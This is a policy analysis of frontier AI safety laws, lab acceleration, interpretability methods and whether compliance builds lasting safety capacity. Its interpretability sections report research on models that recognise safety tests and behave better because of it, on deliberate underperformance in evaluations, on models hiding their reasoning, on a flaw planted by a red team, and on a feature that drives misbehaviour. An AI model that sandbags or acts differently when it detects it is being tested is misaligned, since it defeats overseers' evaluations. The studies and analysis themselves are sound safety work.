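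A shortage of chips probably explains more of the gap than safety rules do. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total compute. Smuggling on that scale indicates a shortage, which changes to European or Californian safety law would not relieve.

The lag could also stay at four months even if safety duties slowed the leaders. Followers can train on the outputs of leading models, a practice called distillation, and they copy methods the leaders have shown to work. If the leaders were delayed, followers would have less to copy and might slow down too.

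### METR's study of Anthropic

Public indexes cover only released models. METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, also covered models the company had not released. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

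METR fitted a trend to the models' scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Globaia reports that the scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have risen by about 29 a year since. The later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In passages quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

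All of the faster period falls after the EU duties began, and most of it after SB 53 took effect. Anthropic also finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. During those months, it halted some of its riskier training for several weeks. Any slowdown from the laws and pauses was not enough to keep the company from getting faster.

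METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration but calls that figure very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The AI Futures Project converts this into a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone. That is consistent with a twofold total speed-up if the causes multiply, because 2^0.8 is about 1.74, which leaves a factor of about 1.15 for everything else.

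Outsiders can't check much of this. METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible readings, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check but said details of the speed-up could give others a "roadmap", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

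The public evidence is also consistent with a much smaller effect. METR's ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable methods of analysis, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. That drop could mean that Anthropic was behind in 2025 and has partly been catching up, which would make 1.4 closer to the truth. It could also mean that rivals' earlier models were more closely tuned to these benchmarks, in which case 1.4 is too low.

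It is also unclear whether the faster pace will last. Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's Mythos model might owe its strong results to an unusually large increase in training compute that the company could not sustain. METR's conclusion about compute counts against that explanation, but Globaia notes that a single jump still fits the data as well as steadily compounding progress.

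Measures of individual productivity are weaker evidence. In informal polls, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that, on average, AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave those answers very little weight because people put little effort into responding and individual output doesn't measure the company's pace. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's total output, based on Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He assumed that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

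According to Globaia, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capability and safety work before METR had reached any conclusions about it. METR's study therefore covers the lab's speed but not the share of effort that went to safety, let alone to work required by law. This gap matters most for the question of whether safety rules divert research effort.

### Costs that a steady trend can hide

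A doubling of productivity could hide the research a lab loses to a safety law. Suppose a lab has 100 capability researchers and a law moves ten of them to compliance work. In the same year, AI doubles the output of the remaining 90, so the lab does as much capability research as 180 people did before. Without the law, it would have done as much as 200. The law has reduced the lab's capability research by 10%, the same share as it would have without AI, but anyone comparing the two years sees an 80% increase.

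METR's estimate is too imprecise to show whether the laws slowed Anthropic by a fifth. If they did, the measured ratio of 1.9 would have been about 2.4 without them, and both figures are within METR's 95% interval.

Epoch AI reported in February 2026 that capital spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4, and in January that the world's AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months. At that rate, capacity grew more than fourfold between August 2025 and November 2026. A lab whose capacity grows that much can run required evaluations and still run far more capability experiments than before, if it has enough people to design them.

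Comparing the leading labs with one another doesn't show whether the rules slowed them, because they all came under the rules together and an equal burden leaves their order unchanged. Meta refused to sign the Code, but the AI Act still binds it, so it can't serve as an unregulated comparison either.

### Weeks of delay and months of lead

The known delays are short compared with the lead over open-weight and Chinese models. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks, which is about an eighth of the four-month lag of open-weight models and a fifteenth of the seven-month lag of Chinese models. The EU Code suggests 20 business days, or four weeks, for most evaluations. If these evaluations delayed a release by the full four weeks, the lab's lead over open-weight models would fall from four months to about three.

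A four-week delay would be hard to see in the scores. At 20 points a year, scores rise about 1.5 points in four weeks, while the 95% range for Gemini 3 Pro alone is almost seven points wide.

Delays can accumulate if they halt training, but not if they only postpone the release of a finished model. A lab that evaluates each finished model for four weeks can train the next one in the meantime, so every release comes four weeks late but the delay doesn't grow. If a lab instead lost two weeks of training on each of three models a year and could not use the time for anything else, it would lose six weeks every year. After three years it would be about four months behind where it would have been, which is the whole current lead over open-weight models.

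OpenAI's chip data from August suggest that the second case is rarer than it sounds, since its researchers quickly moved most of the restricted compute to other models. Testers' time is harder to recover, and a lab that produces models faster needs testers more often.

A delay of a few weeks matters much more among the leading US labs. Globaia reports that the top place on the Epoch index changed hands 12 times between March 2023 and November 2026, and it treats a lead of more than a few weeks as something no lab can count on. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in November on another ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. A month's delay could lose a lab the top place and some customers. But the rival that benefited would almost certainly be another large US lab with the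 same legal duties, so the loss would be weak evidence that regulated labs fall behind unregulated ones.

### AI products that reached the EU late

Companies have often launched AI products later in the EU than elsewhere. Data protection or competition law caused the best-known delays, though critics of the AI Act sometimes cite such delays.

| Product | Delay | Law involved |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | Offline for about four weeks in April 2023 | Data protection |
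| Google's Bard chatbot | About two months after its wider launch, until July 2023 | Data protection |
| Meta AI assistant | About nine months after Meta put off the launch, until March 2025 | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | About five months after the US, until the end of March 2025 | Digital Markets Act |
| Live translation with Apple's AirPods | About three months after the US, until December 2025 | Digital Markets Act |

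The Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to make their products work with competitors' products, among other duties. Apple gave the Act as the reason for both of its delays, but Apple also wants the Act repealed and so has an interest in blaming it.

Four of the five delays ended before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. The fifth concerned an earphone feature that had little to do with the severe risks those duties address. The cases show that EU law can hold up an AI product for months, but they are poor evidence about the safety rules. They are even weaker evidence about research, because the companies delayed sales in one region while development continued. The Epoch index would miss such delays if it dates a model from its first release anywhere.

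A better test would compare when labs release their most capable models in the US and in the EU. The AI Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, so a lab that found compliance slow could release in the US first. A growing gap since August 2025 would be a sign of delay. Researchers would still have to separate the effect of the safety duties from that of data protection and competition rules, which also apply to many of those launches.

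### What Chinese developers must do before a release

Chinese developers also work under binding rules. Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has had to carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the national internet regulator. The rules exempt research and development on AI that the company does not offer to the public.

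Technical requirements from 2024, which China later turned into a national standard, specify the tests. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. Reviewers ask the model at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and at most 5% of a set it should answer. People must check at least 4,000 items of training data, and 98% of those items must be acceptable. The developer also has to train and assess the workers who label its data, and employ enough monitors for the size of its service.

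Reading the 4,000 training items and 1,000 answers that the Chinese rules require checking would take about 167 hours at two minutes each, or a month of one person's time. Most of this work needs trained reviewers rather than machine-learning researchers, since many of the 31 risks concern political content, discrimination and infringement of people's rights. The EU Code's evaluations, by contrast, need people who can draw out a model's ability to help with a biological attack. The Chinese rules therefore probably displace less research per hour of work than the EU Code, although engineers must still retrain a model that fails.

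Waiting for approval may take much longer than the tests. Baidu presented Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the general public at the end of August, more than five months later. Part of that delay arose because the rules were unfinished, so the normal wait is shorter. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered about 300 services, which suggests developers had learned to get through the process.

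The rules have not stopped Chinese developers from following closely. DeepSeek-R1 scored 139.3 on the Epoch index when it came out on 20 January 2025. The first US model above that level, OpenAI's o1, had come out only five weeks earlier. Chinese companies that sell a sufficiently large model in the EU also come under the AI Act, though the AI Office would find it harder to enforce the Act against a company with little business there. The US and China comparison is therefore between labs with different duties, and the US labs' duties require more safety specialists, who are scarce.

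### How much a lead is worth

People who think safety measures endanger the American lead have powerful allies. President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei for a voluntary slowdown, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call. A general slowdown would delay labs far more than the testing and reporting laws do, so people may oppose a slowdown without opposing those laws.

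Compounding progress makes the case for protecting a lead stronger than a comparison of weeks and months suggests. On 10 November, the AI Futures Project considered what would happen in 2027 after METR's finding. If Anthropic's current pace simply continued, the year would see roughly two years' worth of progress at the old rate. If each improvement sped up the next, it would see four or five years' worth, according to Globaia. A one-month delay would then lose as much progress as a two-month delay used to in the first case, and as much as a four- or five-month delay in the second, so the same rule could set a lab back much further in 2027 than in 2025.

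The AI Futures Project draws the opposite conclusion from the same numbers, and calls for an industry-wide pause or a substantial slowdown. When models improve that quickly, safety researchers have much more to examine each month. The group also thinks China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher and follow within a few months. If so, an American lead depends heavily on security, and the laws' requirements to protect model weights would help preserve that lead.

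McCandlish argues that details of Anthropic's speed-up could help rivals. If so, a law that made labs publish such details would reduce their lead, even if it took none of their researchers' time. Present laws mostly avoid this because labs give their Model Reports to the AI Office rather than the public, and California lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish.

For the duties now in force, those who think the burden is too small to matter have the stronger case, at least with respect to China and open-weight developers. A few weeks per release and a few person-years of testing are small compared with a lead of four to seven months. Their case would weaken if regulators began to restrict training, or if a shortage of evaluators turned four weeks into several months. Labs' own policies could also add to the delay. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section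 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, although METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. The faster models improve, the sooner a lab reaches the thresholds in its own framework, and California's law requires the lab to follow that framework.

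## Interpretability in the rules and in the labs

Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Labs began it before any of the safety laws existed, and many of the people who do it would qualify as evaluators under the EU Code. If required testing crowds out open-ended safety research, interpretability is among the areas most likely to be affected, unless the laws also give labs a reason to continue it.

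Engineers choose a model's general structure and its training data, but they don't write the rules it follows. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares training to growing a plant: people set the conditions, but the exact structure that results is hard to predict or explain. Even a model's developers can't say precisely why it produced one word rather than another.

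### From recorded activations to a causal test

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every word, or part of a word, as a long list of numbers called activations. Each position in the list is called a neuron. Most neurons in language models respond to a mix of unrelated concepts, because a model that mixes them can store more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers had once hoped that each neuron would stand for one concept, as some did in early image models, such as a neuron that detected cars.

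A sparse autoencoder is a separate, simpler network that tries to undo this mixing. Suppose a team suspects that a model behaves well in safety tests only because it recognises them as tests. The team first runs the model on a large amount of text and saves the activations from one layer. It then trains the autoencoder to rebuild each saved list, x, from a few entries in a large dictionary of "features":

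x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant list, each d is a feature's direction (a list as long as x), and each f is how strongly that feature is active. Training minimises this quantity:

squared error in rebuilding x + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The second term penalises active features, so most f values are zero for any one word. A larger λ leaves fewer features active, which makes the result easier to read but loses more of the original information.

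Next, the team works out what each feature means by reading the passages in which it is most active. One feature might respond to contrived scenarios, such as emails from a company that obviously doesn't exist. Reading the passages shows only that the feature is active in such scenarios. To find out whether it affects the model's behaviour, the team has to change the feature while the model is running.

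For example, a layer might have only two neurons, where x is (3, 1), the feature's direction is (0.6, 0.8) and its strength is 2. To switch the feature off, the team subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8), which leaves (1.8, −0.6). To raise its strength to 10, the team adds 8 × (0.6, 0.8) to the original x, which gives (7.8, 7.4). The model then continues from the altered numbers.

Finally, the team repeats the safety test with the feature switched off. Suppose the model misbehaves in 8% of runs instead of 2%, while equally large changes in random directions leave the rate at about 2%. In that case, the feature was helping to prevent misbehaviour, so the model's good behaviour depended partly on detecting the test. The team needs the random changes for comparison because almost any damage to a model's activations can alter its behaviour.

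Anthropic demonstrated this kind of control when it amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and the model began mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations. It has also traced "circuits", in which features trigger one another. When a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which helps activate one for Austin.

The method is far from giving a complete account of a model. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but believes even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. On those figures, researchers had found at most about 3% of the model's concepts. They had also traced only a few circuits, by hand.

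### Explanations that citizens can demand

Some laws give people a right to an explanation of a decision about them, which is different from an explanation of a model's internal workings. The EU's AI Act, for instance, entitles people to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI systems. Someone refused a loan needs to know which facts counted against her and how to contest the result, and a list of the features active inside the model would not help her with either.

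A bank can often meet such a duty by choosing a simpler system. According to guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, the standards for justifying credit and loan decisions largely dictate the use of fully transparent, easily understood tools. Interpretability researchers, by contrast, start with a model that is already too complicated to understand. The duty could eventually become relevant to their work because, as Amodei points out, the opacity of such models legally prevents their use in mortgage assessments. But a bank's duty to explain a refusal does not require a frontier lab to look for deception inside its models.

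### What the four texts contain

The main safety rules leave interpretability out by name, though they differ in how much room they give it.

| Text | Names interpretability? | Closest provision | Consequence for a lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | No | Evaluators get access to activations and gradients "as appropriate" | A permitted method, which could become an expected one |
| California's SB 53 | No | The lab describes how it assesses dangerous capabilities | Binding if the lab promises it in its framework |
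| New York's RAISE Act | Probably not | A more detailed framework than California's | Probably the same as in California |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Not in the engrossed bill's framework, reporting and audit provisions | A yearly independent audit | An auditor could check what the lab promised |

The Code comes closest. Its examples of evaluation methods include question sets, adversarial testing and "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately give a flaw), but not the study of a model's internals. However, the Code also provides for evaluators to see a model's activations and gradients where appropriate. Gradients show how small internal changes would affect the output. Evaluators who only asked the model questions would need neither. The Code also entitles outside evaluators to adequate access on similar terms, subject to security.

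Elsewhere the Code gives more weight to what a model writes while it reasons. It uses this written reasoning as its example of a technique for making evaluations more transparent, and lists better visibility into it among emerging safeguards. Reading the reasoning takes much less work than analysing activations, but is less reliable if training has taught the model to hide what it is thinking. Anthropic identified this danger in 2026 when it found that it had accidentally trained on this reasoning.

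Two provisions could come to require interpretability work without being amended. Labs must use at least "state of the art" techniques to reduce the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, for example by underperforming on purpose. If studying activations became the best way to catch this, a signatory that didn't use it would have trouble defending its tests. Labs must also update a Model Report when better evaluation methods materially undermine the report's case that the risks are acceptable. A breakthrough in interpretability could therefore create new work on models that labs already sell.

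SB 53 lets the developer choose its methods. Because a published framework is binding, a lab that promised an interpretability test before each release would have to run it. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, the lab could later drop the promise by publishing the new framework and a justification within 30 days. A cautious lawyer might still advise against promising a method that researchers are likely to replace within a year.

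New York's RAISE Act probably imposes no duty specific to interpretability. This inference rests on the Act's resemblance to the California and Illinois laws, which share its core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. A framework can be more detailed without requiring any particular scientific method.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that predates final passage, copies California's list of framework topics almost word for word. It adds an auditor who reports on compliance and on the lab's internal controls, and who must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises the later, enrolled bill and lists the same main subjects, including risk assessment, cybersecurity and outside evaluation. Under the listed duties, an auditor could find that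 a lab had skipped an interpretability test it promised, but would have no grounds to object if the lab had never promised one.

### Disclosure or a mandate

Amodei's case for government encouragement begins with the limits of behavioural tests. Testers can ask a model about its intentions, but they cannot rely on its answers if it is inclined to deceive. They also find ways around a model's safeguards only by trying them. If they could see what dangerous knowledge a model held and what triggered its release, they might block whole classes of attack at once.

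Amodei also thinks time is short. In 2025 he bet that interpretability would become a reliable diagnostic tool within five to ten years, but he expected extremely powerful AI as soon as 2026 or 2027. If it arrived that early, labs would have it at least three years before they had the tool. Anthropic set itself a more ambitious goal, which was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. Amodei suggested widening the American lead over China with export controls on chips, then using part of that lead to work on interpretability. His 2026 call for an industry slowdown fits the same reasoning, because slower progress in capability would give researchers more time to catch up.

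Even so, he opposed requiring labs to scan their models, because it wasn't clear what a law should require. He wanted companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they used interpretability before a release, so that they could learn from one another and outsiders could see which companies were more careful. In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he still favored starting with transparency laws and adding more specific rules if the evidence for particular dangers became stronger.

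California adopted much of the disclosure idea without the item on interpretability. Adding it would take little paperwork, but a lab could satisfy such a rule with a few attractive pictures of features. A more useful disclosure would state what the test could have detected. Anthropic has tried one way to find this out, in which a "red team" trained a flaw into a model and four "blue teams" looked for it. According to Anthropic's published account, three teams succeeded, and the one that failed had no access to the model's internals or its training data. Some of the successful teams made good use of interpretability, but they could also search the training data, so the exercise doesn't show how much they would have found with interpretability alone.

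False alarms are another reason to wait before requiring a scan. Suppose ten in every 200 models are deceptive, and a scan catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the honest ones. It would correctly flag nine models and wrongly flag 19, so only about a third of the flagged models would be deceptive. Labs would need specialists to investigate every alarm while releases waited. These rates are invented, and a regulator would need real ones to judge whether a compulsory scan was worth the research time.

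A compulsory scan could also lose its value if labs trained their models to pass it. Training might remove the flaw the scan looks for, or it might change how the model represents the flaw so that the scan no longer detects it. A lab could guard against this by keeping some tests out of training, but a deadline and a required pass mark would create pressure to train on all of them.

### Why Google DeepMind cut back on sparse autoencoders

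Google DeepMind's experience in 2025 is the best practical argument against writing a particular method into law. Its interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful for a task that mattered to safety, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The researchers trained simple classifiers, known as probes, on either a model's raw activations or the features that an autoencoder had extracted from them. They tested the probes on kinds of requests that had not appeared in training.

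Probes on the raw activations worked almost perfectly, while those built from a few autoencoder features did distinctly worse on unfamiliar requests, where the team had hoped cleaner features would help. In March 2025 the team announced that it was giving basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It still thought they could help researchers explore a model without knowing in advance what to look for.

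This result covers one family of methods on a limited set of tasks, and the team moved to other interpretability work. But sparse autoencoders had been the field's most prominent technique for more than a year, and a law written in 2024 could easily have required them. DeepMind would have had to keep people on a method its own tests had found inferior, or ask a regulator for permission to switch. In January 2026, DeepMind reported using probes on activations to help detect misuse in the public versions of Gemini, its main model. The probes add little computation because the model produces the activations anyway.

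The Code's reference to the "state of the art" avoids this problem better than a list of approved methods would, but it leaves some uncertainty about what a lab must do.

### Use before releases

Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, reports a real version of the experiment on test recognition. The model's responses often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test. Researchers found that its internal representations of fake or suspicious situations had become stronger during training. When they suppressed such representations, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests.

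The finding made the model's good scores less reassuring, since some of its restraint depended on recognising the tests. Anthropic still judged the model better behaved than earlier ones and released it. The interpretability work addressed the same problem as the Code's duty to guard against deception in evaluations, which had applied to new models for less than two months. Anthropic had been trying out interpretability in audits before the duty took effect, so the law is unlikely to be the main reason for the work, though it may have made the results more useful.

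OpenAI has published similar work outside of release testing. In June 2025 its researchers trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in narrow subjects, and the model then behaved badly in unrelated conversations. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found a feature associated with morally dubious characters. Amplifying it made a normal model misbehave, and suppressing it improved the retrained model's behavior. A lab could watch for such a feature during training, but the study does not show that OpenAI has delayed or changed a release because of one.

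Anthropic also used interpretability to investigate its security incidents in the summer of 2026. Such investigations are closer to the root-cause analysis the EU requires after a serious incident than to release tests, and meeting that legal requirement could become a regular use of interpretability skills.

SB 53 makes system cards harder to use as evidence of a lab's motives. A lab can publish its required transparency report inside a system card, according to AGORA's text, so the card may contain both required summaries and voluntary research. The law requires summaries of the risk assessments that a lab carries out under its framework, while including an interpretability study from outside the framework is voluntary.

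### Gains in capability

Some interpretability research also makes models more useful. If engineers understand why a model makes a mistake, they may be able to fix it, whether the mistake is dangerous or merely annoying to customers. Amodei expects better explanations to allow models to be used in finance and other settings where a few errors could do serious harm, and says Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage. He also cites research that uses interpretability to learn biology from models trained on DNA and protein sequences.

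Interpretability research can also influence the design of models. In 2022, the developers of an experimental language model called H3 tested their designs on a small task based on a copying mechanism that interpretability researchers had found in existing models. The task helped them see what their alternative to those models lacked. This is a clear case of spillover, but one experimental design is weak evidence of the size of the effect at a frontier lab. Gains of this kind are probably small compared with those from more compute and better training data. Much interpretability work, such as tracing how a model plans a rhyme, has no obvious use in a product.

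A spillover could also make a lab's safety share harder to interpret. Anthropic's 6% excludes compute that helps safety and capability equally, so if an interpretability tool became equally useful for repairing products and finding deception, work on it would no longer count toward the safety figure. A lab could estimate the spillover by recording which changes to its training came from interpretability findings and how much each improved the model.

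### Why labs employ these researchers

Legal demand is the weakest explanation for the present interpretability teams. According to Amodei, Chris Olah was one of the first to attempt a systematic research programme in the field, at Google and then at OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders made interpretability central to the company from the start. By 2021, four years before the EU duties applied, Anthropic was building mathematical tools for studying language models. None of the four laws appears to require interpretability work, and a lab could probably dissolve its team and still comply if its other evaluations were good enough.

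Scientific interest explains much of the early work on interpretability and probably why many researchers chose the field. Amodei likens it to basic science, and much of it needs little compute. But scientific interest explains less well why companies keep funding it. DeepMind's team reduced its work on a scientifically interesting method because the method did poorly on a practical safety task. Anthropic set a deadline for being able to detect most problems in its models, and expected such checks to become part of how it tests and releases its most capable models.

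Safety need therefore best explains why labs now assign staff to interpretability, with commercial advantage as a second motive, at least at Anthropic. The evidence is mostly what labs say about themselves, and Amodei was recruiting researchers and arguing for particular policies when he wrote his essay. Headcounts and project records would show whether the teams grew with the stated need.

Since no law protects their projects, these teams can still lose people to required evaluations when a release is near. A lab could reduce that risk by making interpretability part of its required evaluations, but the interpretability researchers would then spend more time on tests that already work and less on finding better ones.

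## Whether compliance builds lasting safety engineering capacity

Required testing can take interpretability researchers away from finding better methods but still make a lab safer in the long run, if the work builds safety engineering capacity that lasts beyond the release. This capacity consists of the people, tools, procedures and authority that let an organisation find and fix hazards after a deadline has passed. A lab could meet every deadline without building any, for instance by hiring contractors to write a Model Report and then letting them go.

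Four tests help distinguish lasting capacity from a rush to meet a deadline: whether the staff stay after it passes, whether the lab reuses its tools on later models, whether someone can stop a release, and whether knowledge reaches people outside the lab.

### The four tests applied to labs

The evidence on whether staff stay in safety work is mixed. Most of the roughly 150 product engineers whom Anthropic moved to security in April 2026 had returned to their earlier work by early summer, although the access controls and network rules they built presumably remain. Required evaluations give a lab more reason to keep people, because the work must be repeated for every major release. Managers can still break up a team, as OpenAI reportedly did with its Preparedness team, though the company denies it.

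Labs can reuse some of their safety work. Campos (2025), founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, notes in *The EU Code of Practice* that the Code's exemption for "similarly safe" models lets a lab reuse its safety evidence for smaller versions. Software can be reused across a wider range of models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used one open-source auditing tool, Petri, on small open-weight models, a 72-billion-parameter model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. But test questions become less useful as models improve, so someone has to keep replacing them. Tools that labs already had also can't be credited to the law.

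The authority to stop a release is harder to judge because labs seldom have to use it, though OpenAI delayed Astra under its own policy. The Code forbids a lab to release a model if the lab judges its risks unacceptable. Campos considers this stricter than Anthropic's 2025 policy, which let the company fall back on short-term safeguards. He also notes that Anthropic dropped insider threats from its ASL-3 security standard ten days before it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said it had reassessed the risk, and Campos suspects it also wasn't ready. The Code covers insiders, so a lab that has signed it can't make the same change as easily, but the lab still decides which risks are acceptable.

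Outsiders learn the least from work that rules require. Campos expects governments, but not the public, to see labs' estimates of how likely a disaster is. Chen and colleagues published their code and benchmarks, although no rule required it.

### Privacy officers under vague and detailed rules

The EU duties began in August 2025, too recently to show whether compliance builds lasting safety engineering capacity at labs. Companies have had to protect personal data for much longer, so privacy offers a comparison. *Privacy in Europe* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2013) draws on more than sixty interviews in North America and Europe, most importantly with privacy managers at large firms. The first interviews, held between 2008 and 2012, lasted around two hours each, and the researchers also examined organisation charts and internal procedures. They chose interviewees by asking experts to name leaders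 in the field, so the findings describe the most admired firms rather than typical ones.

American privacy officers worked under patchy laws and a regulator, the Federal Trade Commission, that relied on a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. Companies could not know in advance everything the commission might object to, so executives depended on their privacy officers to work out what to do. One officer's bosses asked for a wonderful privacy programme and added, "you tell us what that means". The officers joined senior management and spent about half their time with regulators, campaigners and other outsiders. They also relied on trained staff inside the product teams, who could raise problems while the design was still easy to change.

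German data protection officers had similar influence for different reasons. German law was more detailed, but regulators mostly advised firms on how to apply it. The law also required firms above a certain size to appoint an independent officer, who was protected against dismissal and had direct access to the board. Works councils, which represent employees, also pressed firms on privacy.

French and Spanish regulators put more weight on registration and other formalities, and the Spanish regulator punished lapses very publicly. Spanish firms mostly left privacy to central legal staff, while French firms varied in how they handled it. Privacy officers in both countries often told Bamberger and Mulligan that full compliance was sometimes impossible, whereas German officers were confident that they complied. A French officer who knew all these systems thought the two groups meant different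 things by "compliance".

Bamberger and Mulligan's later book, *Privacy on the Ground*, also reports that firms managed privacy best under ambiguous rules and drifted towards compliance processes under detailed ones. The countries it compares differ in much besides the wording of their laws, so the book can't isolate the effect of ambiguity. Bamberger and Mulligan doubt that firms would pursue aims that conflict with profit unless they also faced strong campaigners or a real risk of being sued.

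An executive's influence may also fail to reach the product. For *Designing Without Privacy*, Waldman (2018) interviewed engineers and lawyers in the US technology industry and watched products being developed. Many engineers thought privacy meant giving users a notice or encrypting their data, and few remembered a one-to-one meeting with a privacy specialist about their work. Companies that had faced strong regulatory intervention did better at building privacy into design. These results were preliminary, but they suggest that a chief risk officer at an AI lab who never talks to the people running training may have little effect on the model, even with a seat on every committee.

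### Procedures that signal obedience

The sociologist Lauren Edelman found a less encouraging result of vague law in American workplaces. In *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, Edelman (1990) studied personnel practices at 52 organisations using event-history analysis, which estimates how the chance that an organisation without a practice will adopt it at a given time depends on the organisation's circumstances. She found that the civil rights mandates of the 1960s made arbitrary treatment of employees look illegitimate, and that organisations responded by extending formal protections.

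Employers' adoption of compliance practices doesn't prove that they treated anyone better. The Civil Rights Act banned discrimination without clearly defining it, so employers had to decide what compliance meant. According to *Organizations and Law*, a Talking About Organizations podcast on two of Edelman's later articles, employers responded in many ways, but the practices that spread were the ones that succeeded in showing effort.

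*Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) summarises Edelman's account of how corporate compliance can change the law itself. Compliance staff interpret a vague rule, often to lower the company's legal risk, and set up training, policies and offices that fit their interpretation. Once enough companies have these, judges start to treat them as evidence that a company has obeyed the law, even where they do little for the people the law was meant to protect.

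Waldman argues that the same thing has happened to privacy law. He draws on interviews with engineers, privacy professionals and executives at firms that sell compliance products, along with product demonstrations and industry literature. Vague rules leave companies free to define their duties narrowly. Clear rules that only prescribe a process don't solve the problem, because software can produce the paper trail. His account is compatible with Bamberger and Mulligan's, since a few admired firms can build strong privacy teams while many others buy checklists.

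The same could happen with the EU Code. It requires "state of the art" methods, and labs do much of the work that defines it. If every lab ran the same weak test for deception, the AI Office might come to accept it. The Code has some protection against this. Campos points out that each detailed measure serves a broader commitment to manage risk, which makes it harder to satisfy the measure while defeating its purpose. He also expects the Office to keep updating what "state of the art" means. The Office needs staff who can judge whether a customary test is a good one to do this.

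### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

US nuclear operators built their own inspection body with real influence over its members, which frontier labs don't have. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had the most serious accident in US commercial nuclear power. *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (Wallace, 2011), written by a former nuclear executive, attributes the accident to human error, faulty equipment and poor design. It says that industry leaders founded the inspection body, INPO, in less than six months. INPO evaluates plants, trains staff, analyses problems and helps operators fix them.

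The main study is Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which draws on well over a hundred interviews. Rees describes appalling safety practices at nuclear plants before the Three Mile Island accident and a transformation in standards, operation and management afterwards. He describes the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a powerful force for that change.

Peer pressure partly explains INPO's influence on plant operators. At a yearly conference, INPO shows the operators' chief executives a ranking of plants from best to worst in a closed session, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. Money mattered too. Devanney, a blogger and harsh critic of the federal regulator, argues that US liability law made the operators insure one another, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He also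 credits INPO's inspectors, who had run plants themselves and knew where to look for problems.

It is less clear how much safer the plants became. Wallace counts 400 reactor-years without a major event before Three Mile Island, so serious accidents are too rare to reveal an improvement within a few years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, claimed that both plant safety and its own oversight had improved. Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) disputes this using the NRC's own data, in which some "high priority" safety issues had stayed open for nearly 20 years. This doesn't refute Rees, because unresolved issues are better evidence of a slow regulator than of how well a plant runs. But it does mean that management could have improved while known hazards remained unresolved.

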